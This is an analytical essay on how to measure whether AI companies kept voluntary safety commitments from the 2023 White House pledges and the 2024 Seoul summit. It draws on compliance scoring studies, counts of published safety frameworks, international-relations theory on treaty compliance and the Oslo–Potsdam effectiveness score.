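A forum produces mostly promises, so the first test is whether the people who made them kept them. Wang and colleagues did the most thorough check of this kind on AI companies, scoring the 15 that made the White House commitments in 2023, plus Apple, which joined in 2024. Those promises were made to one government rather than to a forum, but researchers could use the same method after a summit.

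Two researchers separately scored each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators, giving a point if what the company itself had published by the end of 2024 contained sufficient evidence. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

A zero on an indicator means the researchers did not find enough public evidence that the company had kept its promise. The company may have broken the promise, or kept it and said nothing. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, so silence about the other seven was not itself a breach.

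This matters most for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 23%, because Palantir scores zero in its text and full marks in its table.) A lab that described its defences in detail would help thieves, and some of these companies largely don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect. The low scores therefore don't show that the weights were badly protected, but they are a good reason to ask for confidential evidence.

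High scores can mislead too. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking, or marking content as AI-generated, partly because those that made no audio or images got full marks. The eight that did make them averaged 84%. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum to share information because they belonged to the same government-run consortium. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it a point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

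### Twelve frameworks from twenty companies

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because the original 16 signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. MLex (2025) reported that four more companies, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed only days before that summit. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 published frameworks from the 20 signatories.

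METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. If both counted as safety policies, 70% of signatories would have published one.

The end of 2025 is a sensible cutoff for this count, because a company that publishes its first framework after that may be doing so only because California's law requires it.

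A framework can also omit much of what its company promised in Seoul, including the risk thresholds and the promise to stop. METR recorded which of these elements each framework contained:

| Element | Frameworks that contain it | Share of the 20 signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 45% |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | 45% |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | 40% |
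| All three | 6 | 30% |

The six are from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its policy that METR had examined with one that sets narrower conditions for delay, so even this count is now less reassuring.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, held the same 12 companies to a higher standard, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, which means that much of the shortfall comes from things at least one competitor has already put in writing. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven scored zero on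 internal audit.

The 18% figure does not measure compliance with the Seoul commitments. The companies did not promise there to meet the nuclear industry's standards, so a company could keep every Seoul promise and still score badly. The scores are also based on documents, and a lab may do more or less than it has written down.

The study came from SaferAI, a nonprofit whose founder, Campos (2025), says in *The EU Code of Practice* that it helped write G42's framework, one of the 12 it scored. That is a conflict of interest, but the study includes the reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether G42's were too generous.

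Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification. A count of frameworks can't detect this, because it would stay at 12 even if every company weakened its framework.

### The debate about treaties

Even if all 20 companies had published on time, whether that counted as a success for the summit would depend on a question that scholars of international relations argued about in the 1990s.

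*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) assumes that states generally try to keep their agreements. A state need not sign a treaty that goes against its interests, and once it has signed, its officials tend to follow the rules routinely. When a state falls short, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the money or skill to carry it out, or the changes take time. If so, clearer rules and practical help will usually do more good than punishment.

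They called this an assumption because they did not think anyone could measure compliance in general. For example, Iraq had respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and there is no formula for weighing the borders it respected against the invasions.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied with their objection about easy promises in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* and illustrated it with a story. A school board member wants to know whether cutting music budgets does any harm. She goes to concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and in a district that made no cuts. Orchestras in both districts make about equally few mistakes, so she decides rehearsals are a waste of money, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

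States can choose treaties they will find easy to keep, so a count of breaches means little unless we know how difficult the treaty was. Downs and colleagues called this difficulty the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

They also explained why deep agreements should need more enforcement. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. Both gain from the cut, but each would gain more by cheating while the other kept its word. As the cut gets larger, this temptation grows faster than the benefits. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to protect a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't protect a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the model generally predicts that only fairly shallow promises will last without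 sanctions.

The history they reviewed mostly fits. The SALT II arms treaty would have let the superpowers' nuclear arsenals grow by 50–70%. Most cuts in the ozone-depleting chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol came before states ratified it. As trade agreements became more demanding, governments also made them easier to enforce. Some breaches were plainly deliberate. Under the naval treaty of the 1920s, Japan built a cruiser 20% larger than it had announced.

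Downs and colleagues' theory has a harder time explaining the arms treaties at the end of the Cold War, which required deep cuts but had little enforcement. They replied that nobody knows what the Soviet Union would have done without the treaties, since it was collapsing at the time.

The Council of Europe's convention looks shallow in this sense for the European Union, because the EU might be able to comply through its existing AI Act without changing anything for companies.

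Seoul is a less obvious case. If the companies had promised only what they were going to do anyway, 60% would be strangely low, so the promise must have been inconvenient for some of them. Ambiguity might explain IBM and Samsung, which published something, but not the six companies that published nothing despite a clear deadline. Limited capacity might explain a few of those six, since a framework commits a company to tests it may not have the staff to run. But writing a first version costs little compared with training a large model. Most likely, these companies expected to lose little by missing the deadline, and they were right. On this point, the evidence favors Downs and colleagues.

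Chayes and Chayes rightly argue that a weak agreement might still be the start of more serious attention to a problem, even though states sometimes settle for loose terms because they don't trust each other to keep strict ones. California turned a central Seoul promise into law 16 months later, but again we can't observe whether it would have done so without Seoul.

### Putting a number on the effect

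Researchers who study environmental treaties have a formula for combining these ideas, known as the Oslo–Potsdam score:

score = (actual − counterfactual) / (ideal − counterfactual)

The score is the share of the possible improvement that an agreement achieved. It is 0 if the agreement changed nothing and 1 if it achieved everything a perfect agreement would have.

Helm and Sprinz, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, applied it to two European treaties on air pollution. They could look up countries' actual emissions. To estimate what would have happened without the treaties, they asked experienced policy experts in standardised interviews and averaged the answers. They found that the treaties had helped but had fallen well short of the ideal.

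For Seoul, the actual number of frameworks is 12, and suppose for now that the ideal is 20. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) reports that three signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published frameworks before the summit. If no other company would have followed them without it, the score is:

(12 − 3) / (20 − 3) = 9/17 ≈ 0.53

But three leading labs had already set an example, and their competitors might have copied them without any summit. If eight companies would have published anyway, the score is:

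(12 − 8) / (20 − 8) = 4/12 ≈ 0.33

Compliance is 60% in both cases. If all 12 would have published anyway, compliance would still be 60% and the score would be 0.

The ideal is also debatable. Helm and Sprinz warn against basing it on an agreement's own targets, because a forum could then score highly by setting easy ones. An ideal of 20 frameworks has this problem. It leaves out developers that never signed and counts a vague framework the same as a precise one. The table shows the effect of changing either assumption.

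| What we count | Actual | Counterfactual | Ideal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any framework from a signatory | 12 | 3 | 20 | 0.53 |
| The same, if more companies would have published anyway | 12 | 8 | 20 | 0.33 |
| Any framework, if ten developers that neither signed nor published also needed one | 12 | 3 | 30 | 0.33 |
| Frameworks with thresholds and conditions for halting both deployment and development | 6 | 3 | 20 | 0.18 |

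The last row is the most informative because it comes closest to what the companies promised. By that measure, the summit achieved less than a fifth of what it could have, even assuming that nobody else would have written such a framework without it.

All four scores count documents, so none of them shows whether a company ran the tests it described, held back a dangerous model or made anyone safer. Chayes and Chayes mention an extreme case of this problem in a footnote. The members of the international whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, and the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Twenty AI companies could likewise publish frameworks, follow them fully and still cause a disaster because they had set their thresholds too high.

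#### Is the score worth calculating?

The political scientist Oran Young argued in *Determining Regime Effectiveness* (2003) that the Oslo-Potsdam method still had no satisfactory way to establish either the counterfactual or the ideal. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal defended the method in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*. They agreed that accurate estimates are often very hard to make, but replied that critics had no better theory to offer and that a rough estimate may be good enough for comparisons. If an analyst makes similar errors in scoring an agreement before and after its rules change, the scores can still show whether the change helped.

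Young's objection is serious for Seoul. Raising the counterfactual from three companies to eight lowers the score by 0.20, while one more published framework would raise it by only 0.06 to 0.08. The result therefore depends more on the analyst's guess than on anything the companies did after the summit. The formula is still useful because the analyst has to state the guess, and anyone who finds eight implausible can use another number.

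There is better evidence about environmental agreements. *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, by Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, compares the results of two large research projects and concludes that such agreements clearly make a difference. That is some reason for optimism about forums in general, but those researchers could compare many agreements, whereas AI has had only a few, most of them very recent.

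### Companies that did not sign

One can compare companies that made a promise at a forum with companies that didn't, instead of guessing what the signers would have done otherwise. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares eight developers and lists frameworks for five of the six that signed in Seoul and for neither of the two that didn't, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

This evidence that the promise worked is weaker than it looks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first frameworks before Seoul, so signing there can't explain those frameworks. Among the other five companies, two of the three signatories published, and neither of the two non-signatories did. If signing made no difference and two of the five published at random, there would be a 30% chance that both were signatories.

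Nationality explains the difference at least as well. DeepSeek and Alibaba are Chinese, and so is Zhipu, the one signatory in the comparison without a framework. None of the three Chinese signatories on METR's longer list had published a framework, compared with 12 of the other 17. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had not signed, published a detailed framework with the social enterprise Concordia AI in July 2025.

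Another problem is that the companies most willing to sign may already have been the most careful. Wang and colleagues found that the first seven companies to make the White House commitments scored 69% on average, while the eight that joined two months later scored 45%. Both groups had signed more than 15 months before the scoring, so the researchers suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better.

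Comparing signatories with non-signatories can also understate a forum's effect. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, made their own safety commitments in December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit. If the Seoul text encouraged them to do so, it influenced companies that never signed it, and the difference between the two groups would be smaller than the summit's true effect. Comparisons based on public documents also miss unpublished work. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for dangerous abilities such as self-replication but has not disclosed the results, so such a comparison would treat it as having done no such testing.

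Researchers could reduce these problems by pairing each signatory with a non-signatory from the same country, of similar size and with a similar earlier record on safety. They would then compare how much each company's conduct changed from before the summit to after it. But few companies train frontier models, and most of the leading Western ones signed, so many signatories would have no good match.

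### What the dates show

The timing of the frameworks is better evidence that the Seoul summit changed companies' conduct. Three companies had a framework before the summit in May 2024. By spring 2025, soon after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed all 12, and the total was the same in December. If a general trend had led companies to publish frameworks, we would expect a few more to have appeared during the rest of 2025.

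Other explanations remain. The European Union was preparing its code of practice during part of this period, and some companies may have been getting ready for it. Every company with any interest in publishing may also have done so by the spring.

A deadline may change when a company acts without changing whether it acts. Suppose all nine new publishers would have released a framework by December 2025 without the Seoul summit. Then the summit led to nine additional frameworks in April but no additional ones by December. Publishing some months earlier would still have achieved something, because a lab with a framework in April might handle a model released that summer more carefully. For developers that California's law now covers, earlier publication may be the most that Seoul achieved directly, since the law would have required them to publish by January 2026 anyway.

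Companies also choose when to sign, so the timing can be misleading. A company that signs because its framework is nearly finished will publish soon afterwards, and an outsider may conclude that signing led to publication. The four late signatories joined just before the deadline, when a company would have known whether it had a framework ready. Nvidia and Magic had frameworks by the spring, and MiniMax and 01.AI still had none in December. To tell whether a company signed before it began work on its framework, a researcher would need to know when it started writing.

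### Records and interviews

A company's internal records could show this directly. Suppose its minutes from March 2024 record a decision that it didn't need a framework, and in June someone emailed to request a team to write one before Paris. That would be strong evidence that the promise mattered. If the minutes instead show an almost complete draft, the promise probably changed little except the timing.

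The same records could help show whether the framework then affected a model, which is the more important question. The tables above don't measure this, so a company that wrote a framework because of Seoul and never consulted it again would count as a success in all of them. A researcher could search the records for launches in which staff added a test, delayed a release or strengthened a safeguard and gave the framework as the reason.

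Interviews can fill gaps in the records, but the people who know most have reasons to give biased answers. A minister who hosted a summit will want it to have mattered. An executive may play down the summit's effect by saying the company had always planned to act responsibly, or may praise the summit to please the government. Helm and Sprinz put the same questions to different groups and averaged the results. This helps if the groups' biases point in different directions, but not if everyone involved wants the summit to look like a success. Interviewing former employees and officials from countries that didn't sign would also help.

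Selection is a problem here too, because a company that signed and did nothing is unlikely to open its files. Suppose six of the 20 signatories let researchers in, and the records show that all six changed their conduct because of Seoul. Any number of the other 14 might have done the same, so the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 100%. Selection by the company is less of a problem with documents that emerge in court, since the company doesn't choose them, but lawyers look for evidence that helps their case rather than evidence about summits.

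Companies' own accounts can help answer part of this question. Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each. The page makes compliance much easier to check, but it doesn't establish what Anthropic would have done without the commitments, and a company writing such a page afterwards has little reason to discuss that.

Governments could make the question easier to answer by collecting evidence before they ask for promises. Britain hopes to agree its Manchester Compact in 2027. Before showing companies a draft, it could ask each one to give an independent auditor its existing plans for testing, incident reporting and outside access over the next two years. It could ask governments for their planned legislation in the same way. The auditor would later compare those plans with what happened. Some companies might understate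 their plans to make later changes look like improvements, so the auditor would need to check the plans against budgets and hiring, which are harder to fake. Laws and competitors would still change in the meantime, but researchers would at least have a record of what each company had intended, instead of relying on people's memories years later.
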